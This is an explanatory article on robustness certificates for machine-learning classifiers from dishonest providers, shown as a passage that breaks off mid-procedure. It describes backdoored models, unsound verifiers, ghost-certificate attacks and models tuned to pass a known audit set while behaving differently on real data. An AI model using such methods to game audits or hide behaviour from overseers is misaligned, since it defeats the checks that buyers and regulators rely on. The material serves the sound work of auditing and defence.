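# Robustness certificates from dishonest AI model providers: how buyers can be misled and how they can check

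## What a robustness certificate says and what the provider controls

A robustness certificate is a document or proof stating that small changes to certain inputs cannot change the answer a machine learning model gives for them. The provider, which trains the model and sells or serves it, offers the certificate to a buyer, who relies on it. An auditor, who is not the provider, may check it for the buyer or a regulator. Most work on certificates concerns classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed set of classes. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that regulators and customers increasingly ask for such formal guarantees. Its motivating example is a hospital model that rates patients' risk from their reported symptoms, where a typing error should not move a patient into another risk class.

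### Adversarial examples and local robustness

Certificates respond to a weakness that researchers have known about since around 2013. An attacker can usually change an image that a neural network classifies correctly so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the network misclassifies it. Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples. Many teams proposed training methods to prevent them, but stronger attacks later broke most of these defences (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

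Testing alone cannot establish that a network is robust, because a failed search for an adversarial example may only mean that the search was poor. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues used a standard search, with 200 steps and ten random restarts, to look for a change that would make a network misclassify a handwritten "eight". The search found none, but an exhaustive search over changes of the same size found one that made the network classify the image as a "two".

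A certificate replaces the search with a proof. The property it covers is local robustness: every input within a stated distance of one given input gets the same answer. For a given input $x_0$,

$$\text{for every } x:\quad \lVert x - x_0 \rVert \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{class}(x) = \mathrm{class}(x_0).$$

The radius $\varepsilon$ is the size of change that the certificate covers. The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of a change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, so an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1 allows every pixel to move by 0.1 at once. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, so an $\ell_2$ radius limits their combined size, and an attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it over many. Cohen and colleagues illustrate an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.0 for images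 whose pixel values have been rescaled from 0–255 to 0–1. On the original scale, this radius allows an attacker to change one pixel by 255, ten pixels by 80 each, a hundred by 25 each or a thousand by 8 each.

The formula is specific to one input, $x_0$. Proving it for one image does not prove it for another, so a certificate for a whole model amounts to a list of inputs with a radius and a norm. The formula also does not require the model's answer at $x_0$ to be correct, a limit that Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position*.

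### Interval bounds by hand

One way to prove local robustness is to push the whole range of permitted inputs through the network at once. Gowal and colleagues call this interval bound propagation, and a toy network is enough to show it. Let the network have two inputs and two classes, A and B, and let its margin (the score for A minus the score for B) be

$$m(x) = 2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2),$$

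where ReLU, the commonest building block of such networks, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The network answers A whenever the margin is positive. At the input $(1, 1)$ the margin is $2 - 1 = 1$.

If each input can change by up to 0.2, both lie between 0.8 and 1.2. ReLU leaves these intervals unchanged because they are positive. The first term is at least $2 \times 0.8 = 1.6$ and the second subtracts at most 1.2, so the margin is at least 0.4. This one calculation gives a certificate for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range. If each input can change by up to 0.4, the intervals widen to between 0.6 and 1.4, the lower bound becomes $1.2 - 1.4 = -0.2$, and the method yields no certificate.

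For a real network the procedure is the same, one layer at a time. Gowal and colleagues track the centre and half-width of each interval. A linear layer transforms the centre as usual and multiplies the half-width by the absolute values of the weights. (In the toy case, the centre is 1 and the half-width at radius 0.2 is $(2 + 1) \times 0.2 = 0.6$, so the lower bound is again 0.4.) The whole procedure takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

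In this network the bound of $-0.2$ happens to be exact, since the input $(0.6, 1.4)$ gives a margin of $-0.2$ and flips the answer to B. But a negative bound does not by itself show that such an input exists. For example, suppose a network uses two separate units to compute the margin $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.5\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ at $x = 1$, with changes of up to 0.4. The true margin is half of $x$ and never drops below 0.3. Interval arithmetic takes the smallest value of the first unit, 0.6, and subtracts the largest contribution of the second, 0.7, to get $-0.1$. No single input produces both of those values. The network is robust, but the method fails to certify it because it ignores the fact that both units take the same $x$ as input. Gowal and colleagues find that the bounds are loose for ordinary networks, so they train the network to make the bounds tight. Other methods, such as CROWN,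 lose less precision by carrying linear relations from layer to layer.

### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is software that tries to prove local robustness for a given network and input. It returns "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard definitions, under which a verifier is sound if every claim for which it returns "true" is true, and complete if it returns "true" for every true claim. Interval bound propagation is sound, at least in theory, but incomplete, as the two-unit example shows.

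Complete verifiers split the region around the input into ever smaller pieces, or turn the network into a system of constraints that a solver searches exhaustively. The problem is NP-complete, and the running time can become impractically long as the network grows, so users impose a time limit. Gowal and colleagues allowed their solver ten minutes per image, fell back on a looser method when the time ran out, and counted the image as open to attack if that failed too. They warn that their published error rates may therefore be too high. Similarly, a missing certificate may mean that the model is fragile at that input, that the bound is loose, or that the solver ran out of time.

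An outsider can check a refutation more easily than a proof. The rules of the annual competition for verifiers, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), show why. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers generally do not know the right answer beforehand. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce the offending input, and the organisers check it by running the network on it.

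Anyone who can run the model can check a counterexample in that way, but not a verdict of "true". If the verifier is unsound and no rival finds a counterexample, the false verdict stands. Unsound verifiers have been found outside competitions as well. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler et al. (2025) found a subtle error in another group's published certifier. It certified an input as robust at any radius whenever the network's scores for that input were all equal. An exact tie leaves no margin, so a certifier should not return "true" for it. The error was unintentional, but a provider who supplies the verifier could leave a similar one in place on purpose.

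### Certifying by majority vote under noise

Verifiers that trace bounds through every layer struggle with large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by treating the network as a black box and changing how people use it. Add random Gaussian noise to the input many times over, run the network on each noisy copy, and return the class that wins most often. The result is a new classifier, the smoothed classifier $g$, built on top of the base network $f$:

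$$g(x) = \text{the class } c \text{ that maximises } P\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The noise level $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each number in the input. Suppose the winning class takes at least a share $p_A$ of the votes and no other class takes more than $p_B$. Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer of $g$ then stays the same for every change with an $\ell_2$ norm below

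$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the two values are about 2.33 and $-2.33$, and the radius is $0.25 \times 4.65$, or about 1.16.

The guarantee holds because a small shift in the input moves the cloud of noisy copies around it only slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can only change slowly. Cohen and colleagues showed that after a shift $\delta$ the winner keeps a share of at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma)$. They derived this bound from the base network that would lose votes fastest, which has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. In the example, a shift of 0.5 leaves the winner with at least 91% of the votes, and a shift of 1.0 leaves it with at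 least 63%. At 1.16 the guaranteed share falls to one half, so a majority is no longer guaranteed. The proof uses only the network's vote shares, so it applies to networks of any size.

Nobody can compute those shares exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates them. The procedure from Cohen and colleagues uses 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to calculate a lower bound on its share. It sets $p_B$ to 1 minus that bound. If the bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains. Otherwise it returns a class and a radius, with at most a 0.1% chance that the radius is wrong. Sampling also limits the radius to about 3.8 times $\sigma$, because the lower bound stays slightly below 1 even if the model assigns all 100,000 copies to the same class.

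The formula comes with two conditions that matter when the provider may be dishonest. The noise must consist of genuine, independent Gaussian draws, and the guarantee applies only to $g$. A hospital that runs each image through the base network once, without noise or a vote, is using a model that the certificate does not cover.

### Backdoors and commitments

A backdoor is behaviour built into a model that appears only under a condition known to whoever planted it. For example, an image classifier might return a class the planter chose whenever a small pattern appears in the corner of an image, and work normally on all other images. Ordinary accuracy tests will not reveal the backdoor unless the test images include the pattern. Local robustness proofs may also miss it, because they cover only the neighbourhoods of listed inputs, and adding the pattern can move an image outside all of them.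 The condition can also be a property of the machine running the model. Szász and colleagues built networks whose hidden behaviour depends on details such as the precision and order in which the machine carries out its sums.

A cryptographic commitment is a short value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) writes it as $com = \mathrm{Commit}(m; \rho)$, where $m$ is the data (here, the model's weights) and $\rho$ is a random number that the provider keeps secret. The commitment must be hiding, meaning that $com$ reveals nothing about $m$, and binding, meaning that the provider cannot feasibly find a different model that fits the same $com$. A provider who publishes $com$ before an audit can later disclose $m$ and $\rho$, so that anyone can recompute the value and compare. A provider who never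 wants to reveal the weights can instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else. The commitment prevents the provider from swapping the model later, but it is not evidence that the original model was good, because a provider can just as easily commit to a model with a backdoor.

### The provider as the attacker

Researchers designed robustness certificates to protect against an outsider who tampers with inputs after an honest provider has trained and certified the model. Luck and colleagues do not assume the provider is honest. Their provider may submit any weights and training data, and in some scenarios it sees part or all of the audit set (the inputs on which the auditor checks the model) before the audit.

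This differs from data poisoning, in which the provider wants an accurate model and an outsider slips bad examples into the data it collects. The usual analysis of poisoning assumes that the bad examples do not outnumber the good ones. A dishonest provider faces no such limit and can make up the entire training set, or skip training and write the weights directly. Defence is also harder, because a provider whose data was poisoned can inspect its own data and model, while an outside auditor often can see neither. Luck and colleagues add that asking the provider to run a defence against poisoning is useless, since a dishonest one will not run it.

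A single company may hold all of the following at once.

| Under the provider's control | What the certificate takes for granted |
|---|---|
| Weights | The network does the advertised job and contains no backdoor |
| Training data | The data resemble the buyer's inputs, and nobody shaped them to suit the audit |
| Audit set | The inputs are a fair sample, and the provider fixed the model before seeing them |
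| Verifier | The software is sound, and the provider passed on its output unaltered |
| Random numbers | The noise in a smoothing certificate consists of fresh, independent Gaussian draws |
| Deployment environment (the hardware, software and number format in use) | The machine gives the same answers as the arithmetic in the proof |
| Model served | Users' queries reach the certified model and no other |

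The formula for local robustness includes none of the assumptions on the right. If one of them is false, the proof can be correct and still give the buyer no useful information about the model it is offered.

The most obvious reason for a provider to cheat is to win a sale or a regulator's approval. Making a model truly robust also has drawbacks, starting with lower accuracy. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results for a smoothed classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes. The classifier correctly labelled 86.6% of the unaltered images at a noise level of 0.25, but only 48.0% at 1.0, the level needed for large radii. An honest provider has to show the buyer this trade-off, while a dishonest one may be tempted to advertise the accuracy of one model and the radius of another.

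A provider that pays for the computing and bills by the query also has a financial reason to quietly serve the base network alone. Every answer from a smoothed classifier takes many runs of the base network, so skipping the smoothing would save a great deal. When Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the classifier abstained on 12% of the images. Using 10,000 copies reduced that to 1%.

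Or the provider may want the model to do something the auditor is there to prevent. Luck and colleagues use the example of an insurance company whose model helps decide which claims to pay. They also mention an auditor who tests for fairness while the provider cares only about accuracy.

Secrecy alone is weak evidence that a provider is dishonest, because honest providers often ask for the same confidentiality. Zhong and colleagues list legitimate reasons to withhold a model's weights. The weights are valuable property, revealing them makes attacks easier, and they can leak the training data, which for a hospital's model may include patients' records.

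### A hospital and its certificate

In an invented example, a provider offers a hospital a classifier for 32×32-pixel colour images cut from microscope slides. According to the certificate, the model is locally robust at $\ell_2$ radius 0.5 on 940 of 1,000 published test images. The provider trained the model, ran the verifier and will host the model on its own machines.

Each image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). The radius of 0.5 covers a change of half the full scale to one of those numbers, or a change of about 2 steps out of 255 to all of them. If the provider used randomized smoothing with a noise level of 0.25, then for each of the 940 images the model must have assigned the same class to at least 97.7% of the noisy copies, because $0.25 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.977)$ is 0.5. With an error chance of 0.1% per image, we should expect at most about one false certificate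 in the whole batch. The other 60 images may be fragile or robust only out to, say, 0.4, or the verifier may have stopped without reaching a result.

Whether 94% is believable depends on how hard the hospital's task is. It is far above the 57.0% that the off-the-shelf smoothed classifier tested by Sun and colleagues reached at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, which has images of the same size, counting only images that it also classified correctly. But CIFAR-10 is fairly hard. On MNIST, a much easier collection of handwritten digits, the best method listed in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reached 98.2% at the same radius. Telling two sharply different kinds of tissue apart might be closer in difficulty to MNIST. Unless the hospital has results from another model on its own slides, it cannot tell from the 94% whether the task is easy or somebody has rigged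 the certificate.

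## Reading the claim and finding what it leaves out

The hospital's certificate could mislead even if every word is accurate. It states that the model is locally robust on 940 of 1,000 images but omits how many of those images the model classifies correctly.

### Certified share and certified accuracy

Suppose the model gives the right answer on only 700 of the 940 certified images. Its certified share, the fraction of images on which its answer provably stays the same under small changes, is 94%. Its certified accuracy, which also requires the answer to be correct, is 70%. On the other 240 certified images, the provider has proved that small changes will not correct the model's mistake. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) treats certified accuracy as an estimate of how accurate a model will be on new data when an attacker is present.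 The certified share does not estimate this, because it includes images the model gets wrong.

Certified accuracy can also mislead when some classes are much more common than others. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 images show healthy tissue. A program that ignores the image and always answers "healthy" has a certified accuracy of 70% at any radius, but it misses every tumour. The hospital therefore needs the certified accuracy for each class.

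The provider can also raise the percentage by leaving abstentions out of the total. If the remaining 60 images were abstentions, the same 700 correct answers would then make 74%. Each abstention also adds work for the hospital, because a pathologist has to look at the slide instead.

The provider may also have tested 5,000 images and published the 1,000 with the best results, so it matters who picked the images and by what rule. A small test set is not suspicious in itself. Mangal and colleagues note that smoothing takes so much computation that researchers typically test it on 1% of ImageNet's validation images. Even if the images are chosen fairly, *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) calls it unclear what a certificate guarantees for new data. A provider that sees the audit set beforehand, as in some of Luck and colleagues' scenarios, can also adapt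 the model to it.

### Proofs, statistical certificates and attack reports

Providers can offer three different kinds of evidence of robustness. A mathematical proof comes from a sound verifier and covers every input within the radius. A statistical certificate comes from randomized smoothing and has a stated probability of being false. An attack report is a claim that somebody tried known attacks and they failed.

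The error probability in a statistical certificate applies to a single planned run. Suppose each run has a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius for some image. If the provider repeats the run 100 times and keeps the best result, that chance rises to nearly 10%.

An attack report gives only an upper limit on robustness, since a better attack might fool the model on more inputs. If it gives 85%, the true figure could be far lower. Certified accuracy is a lower limit, so a proof of 85% means the true figure is at least 85%.

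How much lower depends on the attack. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran several attacks against the same smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier, with a noise level of 0.5. A long-established attack by Carlini and Wagner fooled the classifier on 98% of the images, with a median change of 3.13 in the $\ell_2$ norm. Cullen, Liu and colleagues' own attack fooled it on 91%, with a median change of 0.83. A provider that ran only the Carlini–Wagner attack could truthfully report a median change almost four times as large.

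Mangal and colleagues point out that "certified defence" can mean a way of training the model, an evaluation on test data, or a check on each input during use, with the model abstaining if the check fails. A provider could truthfully advertise certified training without having verified the finished model on any input.

### Why large language models come with attack reports

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most defences for these models, including training on human feedback, have no provable guarantees. Buyers in 2025 and 2026 have therefore mostly had to rely on attack reports, which go out of date quickly. The same work counts more than 400 papers on attacks between 2023 and 2025, and more than 200 on defences. A buyer should check an attack report for the date of the tests, the attacks used, the number of attempts, and whether the testers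 knew the defence and could adapt to it.

Robustness proofs are not available for these models, partly because of their size. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) notes that neither exact verifiers nor faster methods such as CROWN have scaled to models with billions of parameters.

Smoothing copes with size, but it was designed for inputs such as pixel values, which can be changed by small amounts like 0.1. A language model reads tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, and *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that Gaussian noise is not well defined for them. The model also writes its answer one token at a time, with each token depending on the ones before it, so there is no single class label for a certifier to count votes on.

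Researchers are trying to get around these obstacles. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), for instance, extends the theory of smoothing from classifiers to models that generate text. One can certify a verdict on the text, such as "harmful" or "harmless", instead of the text itself, but the buyer then also has to trust the program that gives the verdict. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* expresses hope that verifiers will eventually be able to prove individual properties of models with billions of parameters.

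### What the radius measures

Even a genuine proof may not be evidence of security. In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest change of answer, which can differ from the distance to the nearest attack. Written out, the distance to the nearest change of answer is

$$r^*(x) = \inf\{\lVert x' - x\rVert : \mathrm{class}(x') \neq \mathrm{class}(x)\},$$

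and a sound certificate states a radius no larger than $r^*$. The formula contains neither the correct answer nor any test of whether somebody has already tampered with $x$. If somebody has, the radius measures how stable the tampered result is. If the model is simply wrong at $x$, the nearest change of answer may be a correction. And for a classifier that always gives the same answer, $r^*$ is infinite, so it earns a certificate everywhere.

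The position paper also argues that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" leads users to expect too much.

The paper considers the reply that even partial protection is useful. Mangal and colleagues had made a strong case for this view two years earlier. They regard resistance to small, norm-bounded changes as a minimum requirement for any model used where security matters. Nobody has a formal definition of "looks the same to a person", so norms have to serve as a substitute. For changes within the norm, a proof ends the cycle in which new attacks defeat each new defence. But Mangal and colleagues concede that few practitioners use certified defences and that the practical impact of the research is unclear.

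Geometry partly supports the reply. Suppose the model is correct on an image with a certified radius of $r$, and the hospital accepts only answers certified to a radius of at least $r$. To get a wrong answer accepted, an attacker must change the image into one where the wrong answer is also certified to a radius of at least $r$. Certified regions with different answers cannot overlap, so the attacker has to change the image by at least $2r$, which is 1.0 for the hospital's radius of 0.5.

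But when spread evenly over the image's 3,072 numbers, a change of 1.0 moves each one by less than 5 steps out of 255, which people could easily overlook. Whether the protection is worth having depends on what the hospital is worried about. Random scanner noise of 2 steps per number adds up to an $\ell_2$ norm of about 0.43, so the certificate covers it. Someone who can edit the images at will can make a change too large for the certificate to cover.

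### Converting between norms

A radius means little without its norm. If every one of $d$ numbers changes by the same amount $a$, the $\ell_2$ norm of the change is $a\sqrt{d}$. An $\ell_2$ radius of $R$ therefore guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only

$$\varepsilon_\infty = \frac{R}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

For the hospital's images, $\sqrt{3072}$ is about 55.4, so the radius of 0.5 guarantees about 0.009 per number, or 2.3 of the 255 steps. A typical ImageNet model takes images of 224×224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers, so the same radius guarantees only about a third of a step per number. Pixel values in an ordinary image file are whole numbers, so changing every value by even one step falls outside the certificate.

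Now suppose the hospital wants protection against changes of 8 steps to every number, which requires an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.74. With a noise level of 0.5, the winning class would need about 99.97% of the votes. For the larger images, the radius would have to be 12.2. Smoothing cannot certify a radius of more than about 3.8 times the noise level, so the noise would need a standard deviation of more than three times the full range from black to white, which would make the picture unrecognisable.

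The conversion gives a guaranteed minimum. The model may resist larger $\ell_\infty$ changes, but that is hard to prove. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) reviews results showing that the $\ell_\infty$ radius from smoothing must shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ for the classifier to stay accurate. Those results apply to certificates based only on the vote shares at the input. The paper shows that a certifier could in principle do better by also estimating how the shares change around the input.

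By contrast, an $\ell_\infty$ certificate that covers changes of up to 8 steps to every number at once does not cover a change of 9 steps to just one number.

The scale of the inputs also matters, because many image models rescale pixel values before the first layer. If the software divides values between 0 and 1 by 0.25, a radius of 0.5 measured after the division is only 0.125 on the original scale. A provider could truthfully print "radius 0.5" whether it measured the radius before or after the division.

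### Changes that the norm does not cover

Shifting a slide image sideways by one pixel makes no difference to a pathologist, but it replaces almost every value in the image with the neighbouring one. If neighbouring values typically differ by 0.05, the $\ell_2$ norm of the change is about 2.8, more than five times the hospital's radius. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) recounts earlier attacks that used rotations, shifts and changes of colour. Smoothing methods exist for some geometric changes, but a buyer who needs that protection has to ask for it separately.

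An attacker may not need to alter the digital image. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes backdoors that respond to real objects in front of the camera. For the hospital, the equivalent might be a pen mark on the glass slide. A certificate for the clean slide does not cover the marked one if the mark changes the image by more than the certified radius.

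### Certificates for altered images

Outsiders can also obtain certificates for images they have tampered with. Ghiasi and colleagues altered images so that smoothed classifiers gave a wrong answer and certified it. The changes were larger than the certified radius but smooth enough that the images still looked natural. Each certificate was still true, because the answer was stable around the altered image.

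On CIFAR-10, with a noise level of 0.5, the altered images had an average radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for unaltered ones. On ImageNet, at the same noise level, the altered images had a smaller average radius than the unaltered ones (0.38 compared with 0.61), but the attackers tried only ten of the possible wrong classes. A large radius is therefore poor evidence that an image is genuine or that its label is correct.

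Later attacks needed much smaller changes. *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2025) shows an ImageNet picture that had a certified radius of 0.40 before the attack. After a change with an $\ell_2$ norm of 4, the model gave a wrong answer with a certified radius of 1.23. Spread evenly over the image's 150,528 numbers, that change would alter each number by less than 3 steps. With the 1,000 noisy copies used in these tests, 1.23 is the largest radius that a noise level of 0.5 allows, and it requires every copy to get the same vote.

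The attack succeeded almost every time against a group of three models voting together at a noise level of 0.25, and more than 80% of the time when the attackers had to produce a particular wrong class. These figures probably overstate the danger to a hosted model, because the attackers had full access to the weights. Each test used only 100 images, and the first figure includes cases in which the model abstained. The researchers paid online workers to judge which of two altered images looked more natural, but did not test whether people could spot an altered image among genuine ones.

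Some attacks that failed to produce a false certificate still did harm. In one test, changes with an $\ell_2$ norm of 2 made a smoothed classifier abstain on 84% of the images. An attacker could use this to leave the hospital's pathologists with most of the work the hospital bought the model to do.

A dishonest provider has full access to its own model and could use similar methods to alter its test images so that correct answers get larger radii. The hospital can look for this by comparing the published images with the original scans.

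### Radii that help attackers

Publishing certificates can help attackers even when the provider is honest. An attacker who knows the certified radius can skip the changes within it, since none of them will work, and so search faster. The 0.83 median that Cullen and colleagues reported in 2024 came from an attack that used this information. The best competing attack on the same classifier needed a median change of 0.92. On ImageNet the gap was wider, at 1.14 against 2.05, but the new attack succeeded on only 63% of the images and the competing attack on 82%, so some of the difference may be because the new attack's median leaves out more of the harder images.

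They advise releasing only the predicted class. Withholding only the radius does not help, because anyone with the vote shares and the noise level can calculate it.

A dishonest provider could cite this advice to justify withholding everything a buyer needs to check its claim. The hospital can accept that users will not see radii or vote shares for their own queries and still insist on complete results for the audit set. If the provider objects to publishing these results, it can give them to an auditor in confidence.

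### What a certificate must state

A certificate can be checked only if it gives enough detail for someone else to repeat the test and count the results. Vague wording such as "highly robust" is also harder to challenge as false advertising. The hospital's certificate contains only a few of the necessary details.

| What the certificate should state | What the hospital has |
|---|---|
| Whether the evidence is a proof, a statistical certificate or an attack report | Not stated |
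| For smoothing: the noise level, number of noisy copies, error probability and number of runs | Not stated |
| For an attack report: the attacks, their settings, the testers' access and the date | Not stated |
| The norm, the radius and the scale of the input values | $\ell_2$ and 0.5, but no scale |
| How many inputs the provider tested, and how many were correct, certified, both or abstentions, for each class | 1,000 tested and 940 certified |
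| Where the test inputs came from, who chose them, when, and by what rule | The images, but not how the provider chose them |
| The verifier, its version, its settings and its time limit | Not stated |
| The exact model, including any rescaling, noise and voting, with a commitment to its weights | Not stated |
| The hardware and number format used for the test and in service | Not stated |

The verifier's version matters because a later release may fix a serious bug. Tobler et al. found such a bug in a published certifier. It could make a model with small weights appear much more robust than it was.

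The most useful addition would be a file with one row per image, giving the true class, the model's answer and the certified radius. The hospital could then calculate the certified accuracy for each class itself and see whether the model classified 700 or 930 of the 940 certified images correctly.

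## Fixing the model first and testing it on fresh inputs

Even if the provider hands over that file and it shows that the model classified 930 of the 940 certified images correctly, the hospital still needs to know when the provider first saw the 1,000 images. A provider that had them before it finished the model could have built a model that does well on those images and badly on others.

Companies have exploited this kind of advance knowledge. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 Reuters report on the Meta Ad Library, a tool for searching the advertisements on Meta's platforms. Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements. It then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what they turned up. This made Meta look compliant without the cost of checking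 all its advertisements.

### Passing on one dataset

Luck and colleagues studied audits in which the provider keeps its model secret. Usually, the auditor sends the audit set, the provider then commits to a model, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that the committed model passes a test on that set. The proof covers only that dataset.

Write $f(h, S) = 1$ if model $h$ passes the test on dataset $S$. The proof establishes that $f(h, S_{\text{audit}}) = 1$. The auditor wants to know something stronger, namely that

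$$\Pr_{S \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[f(h, S) = 1\big] > p,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the population that the model will serve and $p$ is a high probability. In words, the model would probably also pass on a new dataset drawn from the same population. One pass is good evidence of this if the provider chose $h$ without knowing $S_{\text{audit}}$, and poor evidence otherwise.

Luck and colleagues describe the cheating as a game. The provider sees the audit set and then submits a model and its training data. The provider wins if the model passes the audit, would fail on fresh data, and serves the provider's hidden aim, such as denying more than 90% of claims in their insurance company example. Requiring proof that the provider followed the agreed training procedure does not stop this, because the provider can make up training data that teach the model to behave well on the audit inputs and differently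 elsewhere, and then follow the procedure exactly.

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) gives a strict condition for avoiding this problem. An audit is manipulation-proof only if the audited property has nearly the same value for all the models that the provider might plausibly be using and that give the same answers on the audit set. Large neural networks are unlikely to meet this condition, because two of them can agree on 1,000 inputs and disagree almost everywhere else.

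### How large the gap can be

Most of the experiments by Luck and colleagues used decision trees, which classify each case using a series of yes-or-no questions. The data were six standard tables of records on subjects such as employment, credit and crime, and each audit set had 1,000 records (500 for the smallest table). In one attack, the model was over 99% accurate on the audit set but less than 30% accurate on fresh records from the same population, where random guessing would have been about 50% accurate.

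In a version closer to the insurance example, the model answered "deny" about as often as an honest model on the audit set, but nearly 100% of the time on fresh records. Its accuracy on the fresh records was still about 60%, but only because "deny" was the right answer for about 60% of them.

The fairness attack targeted the gap between the rates at which men and women received the favourable answer. On three datasets, this gap was close to 0 on the audit set and close to 1 on other data, where the answer depended almost entirely on sex.

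The evidence for neural networks is weaker. Over ten runs on the employment data, the networks averaged 88.8% accuracy on the audit set and 69.8% on held-out records. An audit that required 95% would have rejected them. Luck and colleagues prove that their method works on decision trees, but they have no such proof for neural networks and call those results preliminary.

They also report that the attacks on accuracy and fairness work when the provider knows only a small part of the audit set. The possible gain is smaller, though. If the pass mark is 95% and the provider knows half of the inputs, its model still has to get 90% of the other half right.

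A third attack needs no audit set. Differential privacy is a guarantee that a trained model reveals little about any one person in its training data. A provider can prove that it followed a training procedure with this guarantee, but the guarantee assumes that each person contributes a limited amount of data. If the provider makes up a dataset that breaks this assumption, the proof is still valid but the privacy is much weaker than stated. Luck and colleagues explain why this works but give no measurements.

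Any certificate that depends on how the provider trained the model has a similar weakness. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) proposes such a certificate. It assumes that somebody has authenticated the training data, and it excludes forged datasets from the threats it covers.

### Statistical tests and published schemes

To see whether an auditor could catch forged training data, Luck and colleagues compared it with the audit set using two common tests, Welch's t-test for differences in the average and Levene's test for differences in the spread. Neither test flagged any of the forged datasets, even though such tests wrongly flag about 5% of honest datasets at the usual 5% significance level.

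The forged data matched the audit set too well. The t-test statistic is near zero when two averages agree. For the ages of one group in the employment data, it was 0.65 for honest data and 0.003 for forged data. An auditor could treat such a close match as suspicious, but a provider could loosen the match at some risk of failing the audit. Luck and colleagues prove that a broad family of tests, including any that compare averages, will miss the forgery. They have not ruled out every test, but they doubt that others would do better.

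Luck and colleagues then reviewed nine published schemes for auditing secret models and judged six to be at least partly vulnerable. Three let the provider choose the data behind the certificate. The other three do not specify when the provider sees the audit set but suggest public datasets, which the provider could study beforehand. Luck and colleagues stress that the cryptography in these schemes is sound and that the problem is what the schemes are designed to prove.

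The three resistant schemes avoid the problem in different ways. In the scheme by Kang and colleagues, the provider commits to its model and the client commits to a test set before the client reveals that set. Both put down a deposit, and the provider loses its deposit if it cannot prove the promised accuracy. FairProof issues a separate fairness certificate for each client's input. OATH keeps checking fairness on the queries that clients send after the model is deployed.

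### Why robustness certificates have the same gap

Luck and colleagues did not test local robustness certificates, so their figures do not apply to the hospital's 94%. But their reasoning applies to these certificates too, because a certificate for a list of inputs is also a result on one dataset.

The hospital's certificate covers changes with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 0.5 around each published image. If two unrelated images differ by 0.1 in a typical pixel value, the distance between them is $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 5.5. A new slide image will therefore almost always lie outside every certified region. The 940 successes are still evidence about new images if the provider was honest and did not tune the model to the 1,000 images it tested. If it did tune the model to them, the proofs remain correct but provide almost no evidence about the hospital's own slides.

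Randomized smoothing does not close the gap. A distance of 5.5 is 22 times a noise level of 0.25, and the formula for the winner's remaining share of the votes guarantees practically nothing that far away. The network can therefore vote correctly by a large majority around a published image and still behave quite differently around a new one.

Cheating on a certificate should be harder than cheating on an accuracy test, though how much harder is an open question. The model has to give the same answer throughout a region, not just at a point.

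### Commit, then draw the inputs

The remedy is to reverse the first two steps of the audit. The procedure that Luck and colleagues propose would work as follows for the hospital's certificate.

1. The provider commits to the model, including any rescaling, noise and voting. The two sides also agree on the norm, the radius, the verifier and its time limit, and the pass mark.
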